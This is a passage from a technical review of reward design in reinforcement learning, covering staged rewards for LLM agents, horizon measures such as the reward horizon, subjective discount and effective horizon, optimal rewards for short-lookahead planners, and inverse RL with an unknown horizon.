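At 32B, the differences are well within the 95% intervals, which range from ±6.9 to ±14.1. At 8B, all five success-only runs collapsed, as did three of the five semi-sparse ones. Size alone can't explain the collapse, since Wu's 1.5B model reached 33.8% with the same kind of reward. The starting policy is a likelier reason. Both studies trained with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts at the same request. GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average, so a group whose attempts all receive the same reward provides no learning signal. Zhu's 8B model began with a success rate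 of 0.0%, so the success-only reward gave it almost no signal. Wu's 1.5B model began at 6.9% because it had been fine-tuned. If all requests were equally hard, about 56% of its groups would contain no success at first, and the other 44% would still provide a signal.

The choice of training tasks can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with the staged reward, and it reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests, compared with 49.9% on a mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

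Zhu and colleagues state that all the stages have the same optimal policy. This is true for an agent that can always produce a perfect plan, but partial credit can change the best choice for one that can't. Suppose a safe plan always meets every commonsense rule and four of the user's five requirements, which earns 2.8 under the dense reward. A riskier plan meets everything half the time and otherwise has an invalid format and earns 0, for an average of 2.5. The safe plan scores higher even though it never succeeds. Switching to the success-only reward late in training would correct this, which is the best argument for staging. However, the switch did more harm than good for the 7B and 8B models.

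The choice of reward also affected other skills. Wu and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered by searching Wikipedia. The 7B model averaged 41.9% after fine-tuning, 36.7% after training with the dense reward and 42.9% with the semi-sparse one. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, but the success-only reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%. The staged reward gave the 3B model the best average for its size (35.0%), but gave the 1.5B model its lowest average under the four rewards (16.9%).

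Both studies changed the reward at set points in training, regardless of what the model had learned. Zhu's 8B model trained on the dense reward for the first 100 of its 500 steps. A teacher following ExpAdaRD's approach would first check whether the current policy succeeds often enough for its attempts to receive different scores under the sparser reward.

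## Three measures of how far ahead a reward makes an agent look

ExpRD needs the teacher to supply a list of horizons. Other researchers instead calculate how far ahead an agent must look before a given reward leads it to the right action. The shorter this horizon, the easier the reward should be to learn from. Three measures of this kind are supported by theorems or experiments. They give different results even for the corridor, whose original reward requires five steps of lookahead by the first measure, a little over two by the second and one by the third.

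### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, cut a task into smaller ones. Each smaller task starts in some state and ends after H actions, so it counts H rewards (h = H − 1 in the count used here). The whole task has a reward horizon of H under two conditions:

1. From every state that an optimal policy visits, the best plan for the next H actions starts with an action that is optimal for the whole task.
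2. The noise in the returns is bounded relative to the lead of the best H-step plan over its competitors.

The second condition is needed because the learner has to find the best plan by trial and error, and a small lead takes many trials to detect when returns are noisy. The states in the first condition make up the critical region. In a deterministic task, this region has at most one state per step, however many states the task has. A learner that acts correctly in the critical region performs optimally even if it hasn't learned what to do elsewhere.

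In the corridor, the best plan takes the coin if it has up to four actions and walks if it has five. Nothing is random, so the second condition holds and the reward horizon is 5. Shaping with V* reduces it to 1. Laud (2004) proves in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping with this kind of reward, which Laud calls opportunity value, always gives a reward horizon of 1 and preserves the optimal policy.

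The second condition is weak in a single finite task, because some bound always exists unless a competitor ties with the best plan. Laud later replaced both conditions with a tolerance ε. Any action within ε of the best over H steps must be within 2ε of the best over the whole task, apart from a small chance of failure. The corridor's reward horizon stays at 5 until ε reaches about 3.57, half the long-run shortfall from taking the coin. Above that value, taking the coin counts as good enough and the reward horizon falls to 1.

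Laud and DeJong built a learning algorithm on this idea. In each new state, it tries every H-step policy repeatedly, fixes the first action of the best one and moves on. They count k^(H−1)|A|^H policies to try, where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. With k = 2 and |A| = 4, there are 4 policies at H = 1 and 256 at H = 3.

That formula counts paths through the task. A policy must specify an action for every outcome, so with four actions and two possible successors per action, there are 4 × 64² = 16,384 three-step policies. The numbers of paths and policies are equal when nothing is random. Pooling samples across policies should avoid most of the extra sampling, but the published algorithm samples each policy separately.

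The resulting bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with H and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. It doesn't depend explicitly on the total number of states, but it also grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of reaching the least likely state the learner needs, and p can be tiny in a large task.

Laud and DeJong tested whether an ordinary Q-learner also benefits from a shorter reward horizon, using a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward known to work well and gave it after every action, every 5 actions or every 15. The walker took 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively to first average 11 metres, and 7,000 without shaping. Delay slowed learning, though far less than exponentially. Longer intervals also reduced the total shaping reward, because the walker received the average of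 each interval's rewards instead of their sum. The 15-action version gave only about a fifteenth as much in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay.

### The subjective discount

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses discounting instead of Laud and DeJong's cut-off. A reward's subjective discount is the smallest γ̃ for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the task's own γ. The learner still uses γ, since γ̃ only describes the reward.

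The corridor's subjective discount is 0.562, the value above which walking beats taking the coin. This gives a soft horizon of 2.3 steps, less than half the reward horizon of 5, because a large prize can outweigh the coin even after heavy discounting. With a prize of 1,000, the subjective discount would fall to 0.178 but the reward horizon would still be 5. Shaping with V* lowers the subjective discount to 0, since the target action then has the highest immediate reward.

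A low subjective discount helps little if the target action is only slightly better than the alternatives. Sowerby and colleagues therefore also consider the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. They limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and require a gap of at least 0.01 in every state. If the corridor's rewards are divided by ten to fit this range, the requirement raises the corridor's subjective discount to 0.576.

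For a chosen γ̃, a linear program then finds the rewards that maximize δ, the smallest gap by which the target action's value exceeds that of any alternative, across all states and under both discount factors, γ and γ̃. As in ExpRD, a linear program can do this because the gaps are linear in the rewards.

The program checks only two discount factors, although the definition also covers every value between them. Suppose the target action's rewards exceed the alternative's by 0.2 on the first step, −1 on the second and 1 on the third. The target action leads by 0.11 at γ = 0.1 and by 0.15 at γ = 0.95, but trails by 0.05 at γ = 0.5. The reward horizon has a similar weakness, since these rewards satisfy the horizon's first condition at H = 1 even though an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the wrong action.

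Sowerby and colleagues first tested the measure on a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square. Of about 10 million random rewards, 5,000 made the target policy optimal. A Q-learner reliably learned quickly from the ones with low subjective discounts, though the relationship was not perfect. The linear program could lower the subjective discount to almost zero. With its reward, the learner preferred the target action on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 with the textbook's reward.

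Across the designed rewards, however, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest. Sowerby and colleagues suspect that a kind of regularisation explains this. Another possible reason is that requiring the right action at a lower discount leaves the program less room to make the gap large.

Their three design principles come from a chain of 60 states with the goal at the right-hand end and γ = 0.95:

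| Reward on the chain | Subjective discount | Soft horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none | none |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9249 | 13.3 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 | 13.1 |
| The same, with −0.7 at each of 19 subgoals | 0.9510 | 20.4 |
| The same, with rewards that rise from subgoal to subgoal | 0.8232 | 5.7 |
| A separately designed reward in every state | 0.2128 | 1.3 |

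The first principle is to penalise steps. The Q-learner learned faster with either of the rewards that had a step penalty and no subgoals than with the goal reward. The second principle is to make subgoal rewards increase towards the goal. Increasing rewards worked much better than equal ones, which were worse than having no subgoals. The third is that dense rewards help only if the designer chooses them carefully. A dense reward with an action gap near zero did much worse than the designed one.

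The case for the first principle depends on the 0.01 threshold. Under the step penalty, a wasted move at the far end of the chain lowers the discounted return by γ^59, which equals 0.01 at γ = 0.9249. A threshold of 0.0001 would reduce the subjective discount to 0.855. Under the goal reward, the same move lowers the return by γ^59(1 − γ), which never reaches 0.01. Without a threshold, the measure can't distinguish the two rewards, because moving right is optimal under both at every γ above 0.

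Wiewiora's result on starting values suggests another cause, which neither number measures. The Q-learner's table started at zero, which is too low under the goal reward but too high under step penalties, so only the penalties push the learner to try new moves. A designer could get a similar benefit under the goal reward by starting the table higher.

In the follow-up *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) call the linear program impractical because it needs detailed knowledge of the task. In their method, the designer only sorts states into tiers from worst to best. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1−γ) times that of the tier above. One step in a worse tier then carries a larger penalty than staying in the better one forever. This guarantees a policy that no other policy beats on both reaching good states early and avoiding bad ones.

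The drawback is a wide range of rewards. At γ = 0.95, five tiers could have rewards of 0, −1, −21, −421 and −8,421. If these are scaled to fit between −1 and 1, the penalty in the tier just below the goal is about 0.0001, far too small to produce an action gap of 0.01.

### The effective horizon

The reward horizon and the subjective discount both assume competent behaviour after the first action. A learner at the start of training acts almost at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, base their measure on what such a learner can find out. They define it through a simple procedure for deterministic tasks, called GORP (for "greedy over random policy"):

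1. From the current step, list every plan of k actions.
2. Try each plan m times, acting at random after the plan until the episode ends.
3. Keep the first action of the plan with the highest average return, and go on to the next step.

With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP uses T²A^k m steps of experience, where k is the number of steps it plans ahead and m is the number of random trials. This equals T²A^H if H = k + log_A m, so multiplying m by A raises H by one, as does planning one step further ahead. The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

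In the corridor, an agent that walks out of the first cell has no more choices, so random behaviour still leads to the prize. One trial of each action is enough, and the effective horizon is 1. If the agent can also quit for no reward in each of the other four cells, walking out of the first cell and then acting at random reaches the prize only one time in 16. Walking is then worth 0.51 on average, less than the coin. Planning two steps before acting at random raises this to 1.018, which beats the coin by only 0.018. The agent needs the fewest trials to succeed if it plans four steps and tries each plan once, so the effective horizon is 4.

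Computing the exact value is usually hard, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper bound for tasks without negative rewards:

H ≤ k + log_A [6 ln(2TA^k) × Q V*/Δ²]

Here Q is the value of the best action when the agent plans k steps and then acts at random, V* is the optimal value, and Δ is the best action's lead over the next best. The bound uses the worst case among states on optimal paths, and k must be large enough that the best action found by planning k steps is optimal in all of these states. The original corridor has Q = V* = 8.145 and Δ = 7.145, which gives a bound of 5.5, much too high for a task this small.

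The effective horizon differs most clearly from a cut-off when rewards arrive late. Suppose every optimal action earns 1. If the agent receives each reward immediately, looking one step ahead is enough, but if it receives them all at the end, a cut-off must cover the whole episode. The effective horizon is the same in both cases because random trials run to the end and collect the delayed total. It is long when only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, since random trials then almost never succeed.

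### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks in which they enumerated every state. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 small mazes, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They trained two standard neural-network algorithms, DQN and PPO, on each task for five million steps. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, and PPO gradually adjusts a policy towards actions that did better than expected.

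In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value under random behaviour is optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared each learner's actual learning time with several theoretical bounds, across the tasks that learner solved. The "typical error" below is the median factor by which a bound differed from the actual learning time.

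| Bound based on | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: typical error | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |

The planning window, the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider, is closely related to the reward horizon. It ranked the tasks fairly well but greatly overestimated learning times. For both PPO and DQN, the effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether the learner would succeed at all. The planning window's accuracy was 75% for PPO and 85% for DQN.

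The evidence on shaping is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 mazes and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual one. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 with the effective horizon and 0.20 with the planning window. For DQN, it was 0.35 and 0.70. Bounds that ignore the reward predict no change, yet their median error was only a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, compared with 2.4 and 12 for the effective horizon. The effective horizon partly predicted which shaping would help more, but it predicted the size of the change poorly.

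If every run ends with a potential of zero, as Grześ recommends, potential-based shaping lowers the return of every trial from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). GORP then makes the same choices as it would without shaping, so the effective horizon can't change. The changes predicted for the mazes must therefore come from something else, such as nonzero potentials at the time limit or loose calculated bounds. In the corridor, shaping with V* reduces the reward horizon from 5 to 1 and the subjective discount to 0, but leaves the effective horizon unchanged.

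### Randomness, language models and images

GORP replays fixed sequences of actions, which doesn't work when the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, an algorithm that replaces GORP's averages with predictions by a neural network trained on random trials. The paper also defines a version of the measure that doesn't depend on any algorithm. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is now the smallest lead in any state. For the undiscounted corridor, this gives 1.3. Unlike a measure limited to the critical region, it can rise because of a small lead in a state that no good policy visits.

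In tests on the 155 BRIDGE tasks, with a 25% chance at each step that the agent would repeat its previous action, PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL's learning times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO's and DQN's was only 0.48. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the best return. SQIRL had the advantage of having k and m tuned separately for each task, so these results are better evidence about why the other learners succeed than about SQIRL's practical value.

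He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that k = 1 is always enough for tasks in which a language model writes out a solution and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. In these tasks, each new token leads to a new text, and the choice of token fully determines that text. The value of a token under random behaviour is then the reward times the probability that a random continuation ends in a correct answer. If a correct answer is still reachable, at least one token has a positive value, so choosing the highest-valued token keeps a correct answer reachable.

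The proof requires all correct endings to earn the same reward, so it doesn't apply to the corridor with quitting, where the coin is worth 1 and the prize is worth 10. Even where the proof applies, finding the values can take a lot of computation. For example, if only one long sequence is correct, the effective horizon is about as long as that sequence. The practical method builds its value estimates into a pretrained language model so that it doesn't have to start from scratch. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, it beat existing methods by 8.2 points on single attempts and by 16.8 points on getting at least one of 256 attempts right.

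None of these measures depends on how the agent observes its state. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on the same tasks with states shown either as lists of numbers or as images. They tried to predict its total shortfall in reward from the effective horizon, the action gaps and the time needed to travel between states. Together with the type of task and input, these explained 9% of the variation. Separate models for each type of input explained about 60% with numbers and 30% with images. In one small grid task, the figure was 96%. A horizon measure is therefore most useful for comparing rewards within one task and one type of input.

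### Two rewards that the measures rank in opposite order

The measures differ mainly in what they assume after the first action:

| Measure | Behaviour after the first action | Treatment of later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| h-step gap | the target policy | ignored after step h |
| Reward horizon | the best plan for the remaining H − 1 steps | ignored after H actions |
| Subjective discount | the target policy | reduced by γ̃ at each step |
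| Effective horizon | the best plan for k − 1 steps, then random | counted to the end of the episode |

These assumptions can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent makes five moves along a narrow bridge, each careful or careless. The first careless move takes it off the bridge, and after that its moves make no difference. The designer wants five careful moves and considers two rewards. The "penalty" reward gives 1 for a careful first move and −10 for leaving the bridge on any later move. The "delayed" reward gives nothing until the last step, and then 1 for each careful move the agent made while on the bridge.

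| Reward | Reward horizon | Subjective discount (with a gap of 0.01) | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Delayed | 5 | 0.32 | 1 |

Under the penalty reward, the immediate reward identifies the right move everywhere. But an agent that acts at random after stepping onto the bridge loses 7.6 on average at γ = 0.95, so it learns early to stay off. Under the delayed reward, an agent that counts fewer than five rewards can't distinguish a careful first move from a careless one. An agent that samples whole episodes can do so immediately, because a careful first move always earns at least 1 and a careless one earns nothing.

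The right measure therefore depends on the learner. The penalty reward is the better choice for an agent with a short fixed lookahead, and the delayed reward is better for one that starts at random and learns from complete episodes.

Only the subjective discount checks the reward against the designer's target policy. The other two measure how readily an agent finds whatever the reward makes optimal. In the endless loop at γ = 0.95, the reward horizon is 2, because ticking once and then finishing beats finishing immediately. This low value means the agent will quickly learn to put off finishing. The subjective discount doesn't exist in this case, since finishing isn't optimal at the task's own discount factor.

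## Rewards for planners that look only a few steps ahead

A designer who knows how an agent plans, including how far ahead it looks, can search for the reward that makes that agent behave best. Working with Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, Sorg (2011) found in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that this is often not the designer's own reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Sorg distinguishes two reward functions that designers usually treat as one. The designer's reward scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent's reward is the one it plans or learns with. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward R, from some set of candidates, to maximise

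E[return under the designer's reward, when the agent pursues R]

If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best candidate does at least as well as the designer's reward. The two rewards need not have the same optimal policies.

The loop example shows why this freedom can help. In the 11-step version, the agent that replans with a fixed lookahead never finishes and earns 8.62. If the designer raises the bonus in the agent's reward from 10 to 21, the agent finishes at once and earns 10 under the original reward. The new reward fails the invariance requirement because the best plan for the original task is to finish on the last step and earn 14.01, but this agent could never have carried out that plan.

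Sorg tested planners with different lookaheads in a small foraging task. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. A planner may have to count up to eight rewards before a plan includes a worm. One that counts fewer often finds no worm within range and moves at random. Sorg added a term to the agent's reward that grows with the time since the agent last took the same action in the same place, then searched for the best weights. With this reward, the planner explored systematically until a worm came within range. Between depths 0 and 8, the new reward sometimes improved performance as much as two extra steps of lookahead. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acts at random under any reward, or from depth 8 on, where it already plans perfectly.

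The best reward also depends on the task length. In another of Sorg's experiments, a Q-learner could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or learn to use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. In tasks of up to 25,000 steps, the best agent reward led it to eat worms. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, this reward penalised eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. At 26,000 steps, the best reward instead rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms. The agent's discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so the task length alone caused the reversal. Under the designer's own reward, even with the best constant added to every step, the agent did not switch to fishing until the task was about 40,000 steps long.

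### Scoring the leaves of a planning tree

Another way to handle short lookahead, long used in game programs, is to add an estimated value L(s) at each leaf, a state where the planner's tree of possible futures stops. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with L as the potential. In the corridor, a planner that counts two rewards and uses V* at the leaves values walking at 0.95² × 9.025 = 8.145 and the coin at 1. Shaping with V* gives 0 and −7.145, so the difference is 7.145 in both cases.

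If a planner calculates exactly and is limited only by depth, adding the optimal value function V* at the leaves corrects it completely, and no other reward can do better. In large tasks, however, planners have to sample, which causes errors throughout the tree. Sorg and colleagues studied two such planners. Sparse Sampling tries only a few possible outcomes of each action, and its values are too high because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates. UCT samples whole paths and gradually concentrates on promising ones, but its averages still include the results of bad moves from its early samples.

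A leaf score adds the same amount to any two paths of equal length that start and end in the same states, so it can't correct an error that affects only one of them. A general reward can add more to one path than the other, so it can represent preferences that leaf scores can't.

Sorg and colleagues compared the methods in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits. They tuned both the rewards and the leaf scores by gradient ascent on the designer's return. With V* at the leaves, Sparse Sampling did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because a deeper tree added more sampling error. UCT with leaf scores did better at depth 5 than at depth 15. With the general rewards, both planners came close to optimal play at every depth tested. These rewards had a separate parameter for every move between two states, so some of their advantage could have come from having more parameters to tune.

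Sorg's experiment with the board game Othello controls for this by giving both methods the same 64 features, one for the contents of each square. A UCT planner that sampled 100 paths per move learned over 50,000 games against a fixed opponent that searched to the same depth. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

- At depth 2, the designed reward did no better than leaf scores.
- At depth 16, about a quarter of a game, it beat every set of leaf scores.
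- At depth 32, it did not differ significantly from the best leaf scores.

Sorg suggests that 100 samples are too few for paths of 32 moves and that the resulting errors overwhelm both methods. Against the depth-2 opponent, the depth-16 agent with the designed reward averaged 0.94 per game, compared with 0.88 for a depth-2 agent whose leaf scores came from self-play. The agents differ in both depth and reward, so the 0.06 difference can't be attributed to the reward alone.

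### Reward tweaking

A low discount factor limits an agent in much the same way as a shallow tree. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, consider tasks with a known length and an undiscounted score, in which the agent nevertheless trains with a discount because neural-network learners become unstable without one. They prove that for any two discount factors, γ for the task and γ′ for training, a substitute reward exists that makes a policy optimal for the task optimal in training too. The substitute adds back the part of the future that the training discount removes:

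R̃_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + (γ − γ′) E[V*_{t+1}(s′)]

Here V*_{t+1} is the best return still available from step t+1. The published proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state, and it adds the value that follows the optimal action, whichever action the agent takes. When rewards depend on actions, as in the corridor, we have to add the value of the state that the chosen action leads to, as in the formula above.

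The substitute reward may have to vary with time, because V*_{t+1} depends on how many steps are left. In the 11-step loop without discounting, the best plan is to tick ten times and then finish, for a total of 20. If the agent counts only the immediate reward (γ′ = 0), the formula gives finishing a reward of 10 at every step. It gives ticking a reward of 20 at the first step, 19 at the second, and so on down to 11 at the tenth, then 1 at the last. The agent therefore ticks ten times and finishes. No fixed reward can achieve this, because the loop has only one state and a fixed reward would favour the same action at every step.

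Tessler and Mannor also show that multiplying the reward at step t by 1/γ′^t preserves the ranking of all trajectories, not just the best ones. This doesn't work at γ′ = 0, where no other substitute reward preserves the full ranking. Suppose a route through B ends with a total of 2 or −1, and a route through E gives 1. An agent that counts only the first reward can't distinguish the two endings of the B route, so it can't rank E between them. The multiplier is also impractical in long tasks because it grows too large. At γ′ = 0.9, it exceeds 10^45 by step 1,000.

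In practice, Tessler and Mannor train a neural network to produce the substitute. They compare pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjust the network so that the stretch with the higher original total also gets the higher discounted total. They tested this on the one-legged robot Hopper, in runs of 1,000 steps. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Training discount | Soft horizon | Original reward | Learned substitute |
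|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | none | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The substitute reward more than tripled the score at a setting of 0.97. At 0.99, the best setting for the original reward, it raised the score by 215, less than the standard deviation between runs (246). A designer who is free to use 0.99 therefore gains little from the substitute, and learning it takes considerably more computation. The method is most useful when the designer has to use a short horizon.

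In a small grid task, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, except that a step in a puddle gives −0.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original reward stays in the puddle and scores −11, while the best possible score is −6.5. With the substitute reward calculated from the optimal values, even an agent that looks only one step ahead reaches the goal at these discount factors.

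### Heuristic-guided learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the unknown V* with a guess, which they call a heuristic. If g(s) is the guess for state s and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1−λ)γ E[g(s′)], and discount λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent counts only the immediate reward, and the heuristic replaces all later ones. With V* as the heuristic, every action keeps its original value at any λ. In the corridor at λ = 0, "walk" scores 0 + 0.95 × 8.574 = 8.145 and "take" scores 1, so the agent walks.

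Shaping with V* produces the same gap but leaves the discount at γ, so the learning algorithm still has to estimate long-run returns. Lowering the discount lets the algorithm use the heuristic as a shortcut. During training, λ rises towards 1, so the agent relies on the heuristic at first and on its own experience later.

A poor heuristic makes the agent solve the wrong problem. Cheng and colleagues divide the agent's loss into regret, which comes from imperfect learning of the short-horizon problem, and bias, which remains even after perfect learning. If g is within ε of V* in every state, after adding whatever constant fits best, then

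bias ≤ ((1−λγ)/(1−γ))² ε

At γ = 0.95, this allows a bias of 400ε at λ = 0, about 110ε at λ = 0.5 and 8.4ε at λ = 0.9.

The bound can be extremely loose. With a heuristic of zero everywhere and λ = 0, the corridor agent takes the coin and loses 7.145. The bound allows a loss of 2,000, because V* ranges from 0 after the episode ends to 10 in the last cell, so ε is 5. Cheng and colleagues give a much tighter bound for cautious heuristics, which are those where every state has some action satisfying R(s,a) + γE[g(s′)] ≥ g(s). The true values of any policy satisfy this condition, and so does a heuristic of zero if no reward is negative. The bias then depends only on how far g underestimates V* along the optimal path. For the zero heuristic in the corridor, this bound is 8.145, close to the actual loss.

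A heuristic can also be far from V* without doing harm, just as potentials an eighth of their true size were enough in the corridor. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues tried the values of two bad policies, one random and one short-sighted, as heuristics. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell across the chain much as V* did. With λ = 0.5, only the random policy's values led the agent to the optimal policy.

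On five simulated robot tasks, a standard learner generally learned faster with heuristic guidance, though the gain was small on one task and the agent may have settled on a worse solution on another. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to the change in reward scale. Lowering the discount with a zero heuristic brought no improvement, so the heuristic itself mattered. The shorter horizon also helped on Hopper, where the best λ was about 0.95, which limits the soft horizon to at most 20 steps, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98.

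### When looking further ahead makes things worse

A shorter horizon can improve results, although the methods so far treat it as a handicap to overcome. On Hopper, the original reward led to a higher score at a discount of 0.99 (3,190) than at a discount of 1 (1,474), even though a discount of 1 matches the task exactly. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains a related effect in agents that learn a model of the task and then plan with it. Errors in the model can make planning with the true discount worse than planning with a lower one.

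Suppose each step along the corridor can fail, ending the run with nothing. The true chance of success is 0.6, but a few lucky trials lead the agent to estimate 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the agent values walking at 4.81, so it walks and earns 0.63 on average. If it plans with a discount factor below 0.64, it takes the coin and earns 1. The agent's estimate is 1.5 times the true chance at each step, so it overestimates the chance of completing all five steps by a factor of 7.6.

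Jiang and colleagues bound the loss from planning with a discount γ when the task's own discount is γ_eval. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the agent knows them, and it has seen n outcomes of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss in any state is at most

R_max [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A|N_γ/p) / 2n)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

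The first term is R_max times the difference between the two soft horizons. It accounts for the rewards that a short-sighted plan leaves out, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second term accounts for errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. N_γ is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition rule, given the rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy could be optimal, and with little data one of them may look best by chance, which statisticians call overfitting.

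The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, R_max = 1, ten samples per action and p = 0.05, it exceeds 100 at every γ, and no policy can lose more than 100. Simulations provide stronger evidence. In 1,000 random tasks of this size, the average loss in the true task first fell and then rose as γ increased, and the best γ rose as the data grew from 2 to 20 samples per action. Longer horizons always looked better when plans were evaluated in the learned model, so an agent can't detect the problem by checking its plans against that model.

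The loss from planning over a short horizon also depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* bounds this loss for accurate models, and *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the analysis to learned models. The extended bound depends on how much the optimal value differs between states and how much the choice of action affects the next state. If actions have no effect on the next state, an agent that counts only the immediate reward loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons may be especially suitable when the agent can't observe the full state, because grouping states together tends to average out differences in value and in the effects of actions. They acknowledge that their bound for this case is often loose.

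When a reward fails the gap test at a short horizon and the agent's model is poor, Jiang and colleagues' results support changing the reward rather than lengthening the lookahead. But the designer shouldn't calculate the new reward from the same model, because in the corridor with failing walks, a one-step agent that used the model's V* as its heuristic would still walk. Returns recorded in the real task are a safer source, and Cheng and colleagues used them for four of their five robot tasks.

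The agent's reward can also steer it away from places where its model fails. In one of Sorg's foraging tasks, the agent could not tell two squares of a dark room apart, and it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. With unlimited lookahead and the designer's reward, it ate 0.0138 worms per step. Sorg then penalised it for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong, and added a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The agent took the long way round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 possible on the best route that avoids the room.

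## Inferring a reward from demonstrations when the horizon is unknown

A designer who can't write a good reward can instead infer one that explains the behaviour of someone who does the task well, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers use it to make machines copy experts, and some researchers hope to use it to learn what people want. The method requires an assumption about how far ahead the demonstrator looks, and getting this wrong leads to the wrong reward.

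Suppose a person in the corridor counts only the next two rewards. They take the coin, worth 1, although the prize is worth 10 to them. An observer knows the coin's worth but not the prize's, and assumes that the person counts the rewards from all five steps, discounted at γ = 0.95. If the prize is worth X, walking to it is worth 0.8145X, so the observer concludes from the person's choice that X is at most 1.23, about an eighth of its true value.

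An observer can also assume too short a horizon. A person who looks five steps ahead walks past the coin to reach the prize. An observer who thinks the person counts only the next two rewards sees them give up the coin for nothing. If only the coin and the prize can carry rewards, the observer has to conclude that the coin's reward is zero or negative for this person.

Knowing the lookahead prevents both errors but may not be enough to infer the reward. If the observer knows that the person counts only the next two rewards, seeing them take the coin reveals nothing about the prize. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a limited lookahead as a discount that gives full weight to every step up to a cut-off and none afterwards. They show that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour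 generally isn't enough to identify the optimal policy for its reward.

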